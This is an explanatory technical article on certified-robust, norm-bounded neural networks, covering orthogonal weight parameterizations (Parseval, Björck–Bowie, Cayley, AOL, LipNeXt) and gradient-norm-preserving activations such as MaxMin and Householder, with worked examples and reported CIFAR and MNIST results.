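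For an n by n image with m input and m output channels, the method takes on the order of n²m²(m + log n) operations, compared with n⁶m³ for a direct calculation on the full matrix. Most practical layers pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around, so the norm calculated with wrap-around at the same image size can be slightly too small for them. Calculating the norm for the image plus its border of zeros gives a valid upper bound, because the padded layer's output is then part of the wrap-around output.

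Sedghi and colleagues also clipped each layer's singular values. Clipping usually turns a 3 by 3 kernel into one as large as the image, so they cut it back to its original size, which can push the norm above the limit again. They found the result "close to the desired value", which is enough for regularization but not for proving a bound. Clipping at 0.5 every 100 steps reduced the test error of a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 6.2% to 5.3%. Clipping the flattened kernel gave the same best accuracy, so one could not tell from classification results alone that the flattened norm is the wrong one.

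### Using it for certificates

Certifying a network with spectral normalization requires computing each layer's true norm, or an upper bound on it, after training, because the running estimate from training is not enough. The program can then divide each layer's weights by the computed norm or bound once, store the normalized weights, and use them for every prediction.

Every other part of the network needs a bound too. Batch normalization multiplies each channel i by a learned factor γᵢ divided by the channel's standard deviation. Gouk and colleagues give its Lipschitz constant as the largest absolute value of this ratio across channels, which can be far above 1 even when every weight matrix has norm 1. They limit it with the same projection.

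When these conditions hold, the product bound is 1 and the certificates are valid. Their size still depends on the margins, which get smaller when successive layers shrink the signal along directions with singular values below 1. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this loss in the linear layers because all their singular values equal 1.

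## How are weight matrices kept orthogonal?

Singular values below 1 shorten the signals that pass through a layer, and this shrinkage compounds with depth. If each of twenty layers keeps 90% of a signal's length, about 12% remains at the end (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Gradients shrink in the same way before they reach the early layers, because backpropagation multiplies them by Wᵀ, which has the same nonzero singular values as W.

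An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of both signals and gradients. It is a square matrix with WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, so ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖² for every x. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs has to discard part of its input, but if its rows are perpendicular and have length 1 (WWᵀ = I), it still preserves the length of every gradient. If a layer has more outputs than inputs and its columns are perpendicular with length 1 (WᵀW = I), it preserves the length of every signal, but some gradients shrink.

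Spectral normalization does not reliably produce an orthogonal matrix. In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, Li, Haque and colleagues give the example of a diagonal matrix with entries a and b, trained to maximize 2a + b while its norm stays at most 1. The best choice is a = b = 1. But each gradient step adds twice as much to a as to b, and normalization then divides both by the larger entry, so the matrix settles at a = 1 and b = 0.5. When they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization pushed many singular values of the layer they examined to 0. The same architecture certified 58.3% of test images against perturbations of size up to 36/255 with orthogonal convolutions, and 53.6% with spectral normalization.

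### Parseval networks

An early method for keeping weights near orthogonal during training came from Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*. The name refers to Parseval tight frames, which extend orthogonal matrices to non-square shapes. They start from the penalty

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. (For a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, WWᵀ takes the place of WᵀW.) Minimizing it fully after every training step would be slow, and could move the weights far from where the classification loss had just put them. Cisse and colleagues therefore take an ordinary gradient step on the classification loss and then a single small step on the penalty:

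W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The update omits a factor of 2 from the exact gradient of the penalty, but this only changes the meaning of β. In a large fully connected layer, the update applies to a random 30% of the rows to save time.

The update does not change the singular directions. It changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), so values below 1 rise and values slightly above 1 fall. The change is small: with β = 0.0003, the setting for CIFAR-10, a singular value of 0.9 rises to only 0.90005. Close to 1, each update removes 0.06% of the remaining gap, so halving the gap takes about 1,150 updates, or roughly three passes through the training images. Every step on the classification loss can also move the singular values away from 1. The constraint therefore holds only approximately, and a layer's norm can end up slightly above 1.

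For convolutions, Cisse and colleagues apply the same update to the flattened kernel, then divide the output by the largest factor by which overlapping windows can increase its norm, which is 3 for a 3 by 3 kernel. This makes the layer 1-Lipschitz if the flattened matrix has norm 1, but it can shrink the output up to three times more than necessary.

Residual networks need a further change, because their blocks output x + f(x). If f is 1-Lipschitz, the sum has a bound of 2, so the product bound doubles with every block. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average αx + (1 − α)f(x), which is again 1-Lipschitz. The averaging weights are learned, and after each training step they are projected back onto non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The projection subtracts the same number from every weight and sets any negative result to zero. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.5 become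 0.7 and 0.3.

Averaging x and f(x) in a residual connection keeps the Lipschitz bound but usually shrinks gradients. The average of two vectors of length at most 1 has length 1 only if they are equal. The block therefore preserves the length of every gradient only if f is the identity plus a constant, and then the block itself only adds a constant. Li, Haque and colleagues left residual connections out of their networks for this reason.

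Cisse and colleagues tested 28-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the Euclidean norm of the perturbation is about 1/100 that of the image.

| Network | Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
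|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.63 | 76.62 | 79.70 | 44.62 |
| Parseval | No | 96.28 | 81.76 | 80.72 | 55.41 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 95.49 | 86.75 | 79.23 | 56.71 |
| Parseval | Yes | 96.08 | 86.89 | 80.19 | 58.86 |

Parseval training raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, but on CIFAR-10 it helped much less than adversarial training. With perturbations whose norm was about 1/45 of the image's, a Parseval network without adversarial training reached 69.10% on CIFAR-10, and an adversarially trained ordinary network reached 84.87%. On CIFAR-100 at that size, combining the two methods gave 39.56%, compared with 51.78% for adversarial training alone. On clean images from SVHN, a benchmark of house-number photographs, the full Parseval network reached 98.13% and the ordinary one 98.38%, although Cisse and colleagues write that their networks beat ordinary ones on clean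 images in every dataset.

The attack takes a single step, so a stronger one might have found more errors, and Cisse and colleagues computed no certificates. They also used ordinary weight decay on the last layer, so the whole network may not be 1-Lipschitz even if every hidden layer is.

Their measurements inside the networks support the argument about lost signals more directly. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the singular values clustered tightly around 1. In its fourth layer, it took 56% of the available dimensions to account for 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 0.5% in a network trained with weight decay.

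### The Björck–Bowie iteration

With β = 1/2, the Parseval update becomes much stronger. It changes each singular value according to

σ → σ(3 − σ²)/2.

Brau and colleagues point out that this is the simplest form of an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the orthogonal matrix nearest to a given one. Over six steps, a singular value of 0.25 becomes 0.37, 0.53, 0.72, 0.89, 0.98 and then 0.9996. Near 1, each step shrinks a gap of e to about 1.5e², so convergence is fast once the value is close.

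Small singular values take longer, because each step multiplies them by only about 1.5. A value of 0.001 needs 19 steps to pass 0.98, and a value of exactly 0 stays at 0. Li, Haque and colleagues use 20 steps.

Large singular values are a bigger problem because they can make the iteration diverge. A value of 3 becomes −9 after one step and 351 after two, and any value above √5 ≈ 2.24 also diverges. Values between √3 and √5 change sign, which reverses the corresponding output direction. Li, Haque and colleagues therefore first divide the matrix by its spectral norm, which they estimate with ten rounds of power iteration. Dividing by a positive number does not change the nearest orthogonal matrix, so the iteration still has the same limit.

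Power iteration underestimates the norm, so the rescaled matrix can still have a norm slightly above 1. A single step of the formula restores the bound, apart from rounding errors, because it sends every singular value between 0 and 2 to a number between −1 and 1. Stopping early leaves some singular values below 1, which weakens the signal but does not invalidate a certificate.

This method runs the iteration inside the network, unlike Parseval training. The optimizer updates an unconstrained matrix, the program orthogonalizes it before each use, and backpropagation passes through every step of the iteration. Such a method is called a parameterization because a fixed formula turns freely chosen parameters into weights that satisfy the constraint.

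### The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential

Other parameterizations start from a skew-symmetric matrix, a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. The matrix A = θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric for any square matrix θ, so the optimizer can change θ freely.

The Cayley transform turns A into

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse of I + A always exists, because the eigenvalues of A are zero or purely imaginary, so −1 is never an eigenvalue. Transposing swaps I − A and I + A, so QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. This product is the identity because I + A and I − A commute, so Q is orthogonal. For example, if A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). These rows are perpendicular and have length 1, and Q rotates the plane by about 53 degrees.

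The matrix exponential is the sum

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal too. With the same A, it rotates the plane by 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, in the opposite direction from the Cayley transform. Both maps produce only rotations, not reflections. The exponential reaches every rotation, while the Cayley transform misses those that exactly reverse some direction, such as a half-turn of the plane.

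A computer can add only finitely many terms of the exponential's infinite sum, so the result is only nearly orthogonal. In the example, I + A + A²/2 has rows (0.875, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.875) and stretches every vector by a factor of about 1.008. The Cayley transform avoids the infinite sum but requires inverting a matrix, and the amount of computation this takes grows with the cube of the layer's width.

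### Almost-orthogonal rescaling

A layer can be provably 1-Lipschitz without being orthogonal. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, introduced a rescaling, AOL for short, that guarantees the bound for any linear layer. As Prach, Brau and colleagues, in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, describe it, the method takes an unconstrained matrix P, computes G = PᵀP, and adds up the absolute values in each row of G:

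sᵢ = |Gᵢ₁| + |Gᵢ₂| + …

It then divides column i of P by √sᵢ. The entries of G are the dot products of the columns of P, so a column shrinks more if it overlaps with others.

The new matrix has a norm of at most 1. For any vector x, ‖Px‖² is the sum of Gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j. Since 2|xᵢxⱼ| ≤ xᵢ² + xⱼ² and G is symmetric, this sum is at most s₁x₁² + s₂x₂² + …. Dividing each column i of P by √sᵢ has the same effect as replacing each xᵢ with xᵢ/√sᵢ, so the upper limit becomes x₁² + x₂² + …, which is ‖x‖².

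For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has a spectral norm of about 1.62. Here G has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 3. The rescaling gives singular values of 1 and 0.41, whereas spectral normalization would give 1 and 0.38. If the columns of P are already perpendicular, G is diagonal, so the rescaling divides each column by its own length and the result is exactly orthogonal.

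The method needs no iteration, and unlike a power iteration estimate, its bound is never too small. It can leave singular values well below 1, but Prach and Lampert report that the matrices end up close to orthogonal after training. This may be why Prach and colleagues found no evidence of vanishing gradients in AOL networks or in two other designs that allow singular values below 1. Singular values of 0.9 in every layer would shrink a signal by 88% over twenty layers, but training seems able to avoid this without an orthogonality constraint.

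### Convolutions

Orthogonalizing a flattened kernel does not make the convolution orthogonal, so the methods for dense layers need adapting. A wrap-around convolution has a separate matrix for each spatial frequency. In 2021 Trockman and Kolter applied the Cayley transform to each of these matrices, and a method called LOT replaces each one with its nearest orthogonal matrix. Both methods process one matrix per frequency, so the amount of computation grows with image size, and every prediction needs Fourier transforms. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) use the exponential series, with repeated convolutions in place of matrix powers. According to Prach and colleagues, SOC computes 5 terms during training and 12 for predictions. AOL is easier to adapt, because the entries of G can be computed directly from the kernel.

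Li, Haque and colleagues build their orthogonal convolutions, called BCOP, from very small ones. Each small convolution splits the channels at every pixel into two perpendicular parts and moves one part by one pixel. The parts remain perpendicular, so the total length does not change. Alternating horizontal and vertical moves produces a larger kernel. The set of orthogonal convolutions consists of many disconnected pieces (258 for one-dimensional kernels of width 3 with 64 channels), and gradient descent cannot jump between them. Li, Haque and colleagues proved that doubling the number of channels lets a single piece represent every convolution that their construction can produce. They also showed that if the image is padded with zeros instead of wrapped around, only kernels of size 1 can be orthogonal.

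### Moving along the set of orthogonal matrices

The optimizer can keep the weights orthogonal without an added penalty or formula. In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues start with an orthogonal matrix and choose each update so that the next matrix is also orthogonal.

Let G now be the gradient of the loss with respect to X. An ordinary step would subtract a multiple of G and usually break the constraint. The product XᵀG has a symmetric part, which would stretch or shear the matrix, and a skew-symmetric part, S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2, which only rotates it. The projected gradient keeps the second part:

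G − X · (XᵀG + GᵀX)/2 = X · S.

The projection alone is not enough, because even a step in this direction follows a straight line, and the set of orthogonal matrices is curved. The optimizer therefore multiplies by a rotation,

X ← X · exp(−ηS),

where η is the step size. Both factors are orthogonal, so the product is as well. For instance, suppose X is the identity and G has rows (−1, 0.4) and (0, −1). An ordinary step would enlarge both diagonal entries. The projection removes that part and leaves S with rows (0, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0), so a step size of 0.1 rotates the matrix by 0.02 radians.

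Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would be too slow. Hu and colleagues observe that large networks train with small learning rates, around 0.001, so the exponent is small and a short series approximates the exponential accurately. If the exponent's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, they stop after the squared term. They add the third-power term for norms up to 0.25 and the fourth-power term for norms up to 1, and compute the full exponential for larger norms. SOC cannot save as much computation this way because it exponentiates the whole parameter rather than a small update.

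Each shortened series introduces a small error, which below 0.05 stretches the matrix by at most about two parts in ten million. Over 10,000 such steps, the stretching could reach 0.2%, so Hu and colleagues replace X with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each pass through the data. They find this matrix by taking the singular value decomposition of X and setting every singular value to 1.

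They also adapt Lookahead, a technique that stabilizes training by regularly moving the weights halfway back to an earlier position. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, so they return to the earlier matrix and apply half of the accumulated rotation instead. On CIFAR-10, leaving out either the Lookahead step or the periodic correction lowered certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by less than one percentage point.

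LipNeXt uses a version of Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each entry of the update using past gradients. The formula in the paper takes the skew-symmetric part before computing the exponential, but the published pseudocode omits this step. Without it, the exponential may not be orthogonal.

### An architecture without convolutions

Brau and colleagues know of no comparable optimizer that works directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt avoids the problem by having no convolutions. Each block first adds a learned number to every pixel position, so that the output of later layers can depend on position. It then multiplies the channels at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some of the resulting channels by one pixel, and multiplies by Rᵀ. The usual setting shifts one sixteenth of the channels in each of the four directions, with wrap-around at the edges. The block ends with a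 second orthogonal matrix, an offset and an activation function. Shifting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length. It is also the only step that moves information between pixels, and removing it cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about depthwise convolutions, which apply a separate kernel to each channel. According to the theorem, such a convolution with wrap-around preserves length only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign. This is true only if the image is large relative to the kernel, a condition they do not state. On a signal of length 3, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length, because the squares of its entries add up to 1 and it is perpendicular to its own shifted copies (4/9 − 2/9 − 2/9 = 0). For a kernel of width k,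 a signal of length 2k − 1 is long enough. The kernel and its copy shifted by k − 1 then overlap in only one position, so the product of the first and last entries must be zero, and repeating the argument on the shorter kernel leaves a single entry. Ordinary images easily satisfy the condition for 3 by 3 kernels.

### Guarantees and costs

The three routes differ mainly in where they do the extra work.

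| Route | Guarantee | Extra work in training | Extra work for a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (Parseval networks) | Approximate, so certificates require measuring the norms afterwards | One small update per layer after each step | None |
| Parameterization (Björck–Bowie, Cayley, exponential, AOL) | Holds for all parameter values, apart from cut-off series and rounding | Computing the map and its derivative at every step | None if the program stores the finished weights, but some convolutions need Fourier transforms or repeated convolutions |
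| Optimizer (LipNeXt) | Holds after each correction, with a tiny drift in between | At most five matrix multiplications per update, and one decomposition per pass through the data | None |

A penalty takes little computation and fits almost any architecture, but it cannot support a certificate by itself. Parameterizations can support one and work with ordinary optimizers, but the time and memory they need depend heavily on the map. On one network, Li, Haque and colleagues measured 0.138 seconds per training step with BCOP and 0.041 with standard convolutions. Prach and colleagues found that SOC took about three times as long to train as a standard convolution, while AOL took about as long as a standard convolution in small networks but longer in large ones. The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 gigabytes of GPU memory.

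Enforcing orthogonality in the optimizer avoids differentiating through a parameterization map, which helps at large scale. On eight H100 GPUs, Hu and colleagues trained a LipNeXt network with one billion parameters at 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch. BRONet, which parameterizes its convolutions in frequency space, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters. The two architectures differ in more than their optimizers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the update rule. Hu and colleagues built their optimizer for square matrices, so the layers it trains cannot change the number of channels.

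## Which activation functions suit a norm-bounded network?

Orthogonal weight matrices preserve length, but a network made only of linear layers computes a linear function. The activation function has to make the network nonlinear without shrinking signals and gradients. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, so it leaves the product bound unchanged, but it still shrinks both. It turns (3, −4), a vector of length 5, into (3, 0), which has length 3. In backpropagation, it keeps the gradient entries of neurons with positive inputs and sets the others to zero. A norm-bounded network cannot compensate with larger weights as an ordinary network can.

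### The absolute value

The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network computes it with two hidden neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Each has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2, twice the true Lipschitz constant of |x|. Dividing both matrices by √2 reduces their norms to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2 instead of |x|.

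With one hidden layer, no other weights give a larger multiple of |x|. Suppose the network computes s|x|. For large positive x, only neurons with positive input weights contribute to the slope, so the products of their input and output weights must add up to s. For large negative x, only neurons with negative input weights contribute, so their products must add up to −s. The absolute values of all these products therefore add up to at least 2s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most the product of the two matrix norms, which is 1, so s is at most 1/2.

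A second hidden layer can raise the slope to about 0.56. The first hidden layer's output has components of |x|/2 in one direction and x/2 in a perpendicular direction. The second layer can keep the |x|/2 and turn the x/2 into |x|/4, and the last layer can combine them into √(1/4 + 1/16) · |x|.

In the maximum norm, extra layers do not help. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved that a ReLU network of any depth needs a product bound of at least 2 to compute |x|. Their proof follows each neuron's slope along a straight line through the input space. They add up all the rises and falls of the slope, plus its size at each end of the line, and call the total the intrinsic variability. It is 4 for |x|, whose slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at both ends, and 2 for a straight line of slope 1. A linear layer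 multiplies the largest variability among its neurons by at most its norm. ReLU cannot increase the variability, because the slope of a function that drops below zero and returns already goes from negative to positive, and ReLU only inserts a flat stretch in between. A network with product bound k therefore has a variability of at most 2k, so |x| requires k ≥ 2.

Functions that oscillate need much larger bounds. The slope of sin x never exceeds 1, but it swings between 1 and −1 ten times over ten half-waves. A ReLU network that follows the curve over that range has a variability of at least 22 and a product bound of at least 11.

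Huster and colleagues say their result also limits networks with Euclidean bounds, but they rely on the inequality ‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖∞, which fails for the column (1, 1). There the left side is √2 and the right side is 1. The network with slope 0.56 is a counterexample to the extended claim, since scaling it up to |x| requires a product bound of only 1.79.

They also trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST and penalized its product bound. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified region at first, but eventually only reduced clean accuracy. The same happened on the training images, which suggests that the networks were too inflexible to fit the data with large margins.

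### A theorem about monotone activations

Anil and colleagues proved a limit for Euclidean distance that holds at any depth. It applies to networks with a single output whose weight matrices all have a spectral norm of at most 1. The activation function must be 1-Lipschitz, act on each neuron separately and never decrease, as is true of ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 at almost every input, the network is linear (apart from a constant offset). A signed distance function, which would give exact certificates, has a gradient of this length, so these networks can match it only when the decision boundary is flat.

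The proof works backwards from the output. The gradient is a product of three factors: the last row of weights w, a diagonal matrix D that holds the slopes of the last activations, and the Jacobian of everything before them (the matrix of all its partial derivatives). No factor can increase the length, and the product has length 1, so wD and w must both have length 1. Their squared lengths differ by

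‖w‖² − ‖wD‖² = the sum of wᵢ²(1 − dᵢ²) over all neurons i.

The slopes dᵢ lie between 0 and 1, so no term is negative. Since the terms sum to zero, each term is zero, and dᵢ = 1 for every neuron with a nonzero weight wᵢ. The activations of these neurons therefore have slope 1 at almost every input, so they can only add a constant. The last two linear layers then merge into one. Repeating the argument removes each earlier activation in turn, until a single linear layer is left.

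Both conditions on the activation are necessary. The absolute value acts on each neuron separately but is not monotone. Its slope is −1 for negative inputs, so dᵢ² = 1 no longer implies dᵢ = 1. Sorting several neurons together mixes their values, so D is not diagonal. Activations designed for norm-bounded networks use one of these two exceptions.

Few real tasks need a gradient of length 1 everywhere, but ReLU networks still use less slope than the bound allows. Anil and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz bound of 10. The largest slope they observed in the ReLU network was closer to 8, and the singular values of its Jacobian ranged from 4 to 8. In a network with a sorting activation, the singular values were between 9 and 10. Tighter bounds also made the ReLU neurons positive more often. In the worst case, about 10% were positive on every training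 image, so they added no nonlinearity. Without a constraint, almost no neuron was positive on more than 40% of the images.

### GroupSort, MaxMin and FullSort

GroupSort divides the neurons of a layer into groups of equal size and sorts the values within each group. It is called MaxMin when each group has two neurons and FullSort when one group covers the whole layer. Chernodub and Nowicki had proposed MaxMin in 2016 under another name. MaxMin turns (1, 5, 4, −2) into (5, 1, 4, −2), and FullSort turns it into (5, 4, 1, −2). Some versions sort in ascending order, which makes no difference because the next weight matrix can reorder the values.

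GroupSort rearranges the values within each group in the same way as long as their ranking stays the same, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. For a MaxMin pair with the larger value second, the Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying a vector by a permutation matrix does not change its length, so backpropagation through GroupSort leaves the length of the gradient unchanged, a property called gradient norm preservation. GroupSort can bring two inputs closer together, since (1, 5) and (5, 1) both become (5, 1), but it can never move them further apart.

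A network with MaxMin activation can compute |x| exactly with weight matrices of norm 1. The column (1, −1)/√2 maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2). MaxMin sorts this pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the row (1, −1)/√2 maps the result to |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

MaxMin can also imitate ReLU, because sorting the pair (x, 0) puts ReLU(x) first. The extra zeros do not increase any matrix norm, so a MaxMin network twice as wide can compute anything a norm-bounded ReLU network can.

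A deep enough network can represent the same functions whatever the group size. FullSort can act like MaxMin if the preceding layer adds a different large offset to each pair, so that values from different pairs never change places. Anil and colleagues also build FullSort from several MaxMin layers, which swap neighbouring values until the whole list is in order. FullSort needs fewer layers for some functions but is harder to train. In a three-layer MNIST classifier with orthogonal weights, the test error was 1.25% with MaxMin, 1.43% with groups of four, 1.54% with ReLU and 2.06% with FullSort.

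MaxMin became the usual choice. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) lists five papers on certified classifiers that use it, including *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*.

### How much sorting helps

Anil and colleagues tested how flexible these networks are by using them to estimate the Wasserstein distance between two sets of points. This is the smallest average distance the points of the first set must move to turn it into the second. It also equals the largest possible difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's average on one set and its average on the other. A 1-Lipschitz network trained to maximize this difference therefore estimates the distance, and the estimate is too low if the network cannot represent the best function.

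The first test measured the distance between a single point at the origin and a sphere of radius 1 around it. The true distance is 1, and the best function is a cone with slope 1. The table shows the distance estimates for networks with norm-bounded weights. Maxout keeps only the largest value in each group.

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
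|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rescaling the output does not always fix a ReLU network. When the target was three cones side by side, networks with ordinary activations distorted the function's shape to make it steeper.

A cone suits norm-preserving activations perfectly because its slope is 1 everywhere except at the tip, so Anil and colleagues also measured the distance between real images and the output of a trained image generator. They used three-layer networks with 720 neurons per layer. Higher estimates are again better.

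| Activation | Weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Spectral normalization | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| MaxMin | Spectral normalization | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| ReLU | Orthogonal | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | Orthogonal | 2.16 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of nine | Orthogonal | 2.31 | 2.23 |

On MNIST, changing only the activation raised the estimate by 0.41 and changing only the weights raised it by 0.45, but changing both raised it by 1.21. One would expect this if each component loses part of the gradient, because fixing one still leaves the loss in the other.

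Sorting activations like MaxMin do not have this advantage in networks without a Lipschitz constraint. An unconstrained 28-layer wide residual network reached 95.29% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ReLU and 94.57% with MaxMin.

### Householder activations

Singla and colleagues generalized MaxMin to a family of activations based on reflections. Choose a vector v of length 1 and consider the plane through the origin perpendicular to it. The Householder activation leaves a vector z unchanged if it lies on the side that v points to, and otherwise reflects it across the plane:

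σ(z) = z if v · z > 0, and z − 2(v · z)v otherwise.

On the plane v · z = 0, both formulas give z, so the function is continuous. Its Jacobian is either the identity or a reflection, both of which are orthogonal, so the activation preserves gradient norm for every choice of v.

MaxMin is the case v = (1, −1)/√2. The condition v · z > 0 then means z₁ > z₂, so a pair in descending order stays as it is. Otherwise, the formula subtracts z₁ − z₂ from the first entry and adds it to the second, which gives (z₂, z₁).

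Singla and colleagues also proved that if a continuous activation applies one orthogonal matrix, Q₁, on one side of a plane and a different one, Q₂, on the other, the two matrices must differ by a reflection. They must agree on the plane, so Q₁ᵀQ₂ leaves every vector in the plane unchanged. Since Q₁ᵀQ₂ is orthogonal, it must send a vector v perpendicular to the plane to either v or −v. Sending v to v would make Q₁ and Q₂ equal, so it sends v to −v, which makes it a reflection. Larger GroupSort groups follow the same rule, because two values change places exactly where they are equal, and swapping them is a reflection.

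Singla and colleagues pair up a layer's m neurons and use a separate reflection for each pair. This divides the layer's space into 2^(m/2) regions, as MaxMin does, whereas a single reflection of the whole layer would give only two. Each pair has a learnable angle θ that sets the reflection vector v = (sin(θ/2), −cos(θ/2)). Training starts at θ = 90°, which is MaxMin. At θ = 180°, the activation replaces the first value with its absolute value and leaves the second unchanged. In convolutional layers, each pair of channels uses the same angle at every pixel.

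Applying MaxMin twice does the same as applying it once, because the first application already puts the pair in order. Reflections at different angles, however, can fold the plane again. Applying n of them in sequence takes n matrix multiplications, so Singla and colleagues designed a higher-order version that needs only one. It divides the plane into 2n sectors around the origin and alternates between reflecting and rotating them. The reflecting sectors must together cover half the circle, which leaves 2n − 1 angles to learn for each pair.

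### Absolute values between rotations

MaxMin is also an absolute value in rotated coordinates. The larger of two numbers is half of their sum plus half the size of their difference, and the smaller is half of their sum minus the same amount. One can therefore rotate the pair (x₁, x₂) by 45 degrees to get

((x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2),

take the absolute value of the first entry, and rotate back. For (1, 5), the rotation gives about (−2.83, 4.24), the absolute value changes this to (2.83, 4.24), and the reverse rotation gives (5, 1).

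In a network with orthogonal weight matrices, the neighbouring layers can perform rotations, so the activation doesn't have to. Hu and colleagues therefore use a simpler activation in LipNeXt, called β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of the first βd of a layer's d channels and leaves the rest unchanged. It is linear at β = 0, can express MaxMin at β = 0.5, and takes the absolute value of every channel at β = 1. The default is β = 0.75.

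### Choosing among norm-preserving activations

The same reasoning applies to the learnable angle in a Householder pair. Changing the angle only rotates the coordinates before and after the activation, so it adds no new functions if the weight matrices can be any orthogonal matrices. Any difference in accuracy must then come from training or from restrictions on the weights.

Singla and colleagues compared the activations on CIFAR-10 in networks of eight different depths, all with skew orthogonal convolutions. The table shows the percentage certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Only the networks in the third column use last-layer normalization, which fixes the length of the last layer's rows but not their directions.

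| Depth | MaxMin | MaxMin, last layer normalized | Householder | Householder, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.18 | 59.58 | 60.12 | 59.66 |
| 10 | 60.86 | 61.08 | 61.52 | 61.44 |
| 15 | 61.36 | 61.94 | 61.92 | 62.21 |
| 20 | 61.87 | 61.44 | 61.76 | 61.58 |
| 25 | 60.17 | 61.21 | 61.50 | 61.24 |
| 30 | 59.06 | 58.97 | 59.90 | 60.01 |
| 35 | 58.50 | 59.05 | 61.05 | 58.61 |
| 40 | 54.39 | 58.27 | 58.12 | 54.96 |

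The Householder activation beat MaxMin at seven of the eight depths, by as much as 3.73 percentage points with 40 layers. But changing only the last layer of the 40-layer MaxMin network improved it just as much, so its low score probably reflects a training problem that either change can relieve. At their best depths, MaxMin reached 61.87% and the Householder activation 61.92%. The second-order Householder activation is more flexible than the first-order one but beat it at only two depths.

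On CIFAR-100, with a normalized last layer in every network compared, the Householder activation gained between 0.45 and 1.13 points at depths up to 35, and 3.08 points at depth 40. It added almost nothing to the running time. The two 40-layer networks each took about 17.19 seconds to classify the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

Hu and colleagues tested β-Abs in a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters. The table shows clean and certified accuracy in per cent.

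| Activation | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 84.4 | 72.7 | 42.6 | 56.9 | 43.5 |
| β-Abs, β = 0.5 | 84.6 | 72.9 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 43.8 |
| β-Abs, β = 0.75 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| β-Abs, β = 1 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 42.3 | 56.5 | 43.2 |

Hu and colleagues point out that MaxMin and β-Abs at β = 0.5 should be equally expressive, yet their scores differ by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.75 changes the score by only slightly more, 0.3 to 0.4 points, and the table doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs. The order of the four activations is nearly the same in every column, which is weak evidence for a real effect. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline at β = 1 to the loss of channels that pass a signal through unchanged. A large offset could restore this behavior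 by keeping a channel positive, but the network would have to learn that offset during training.

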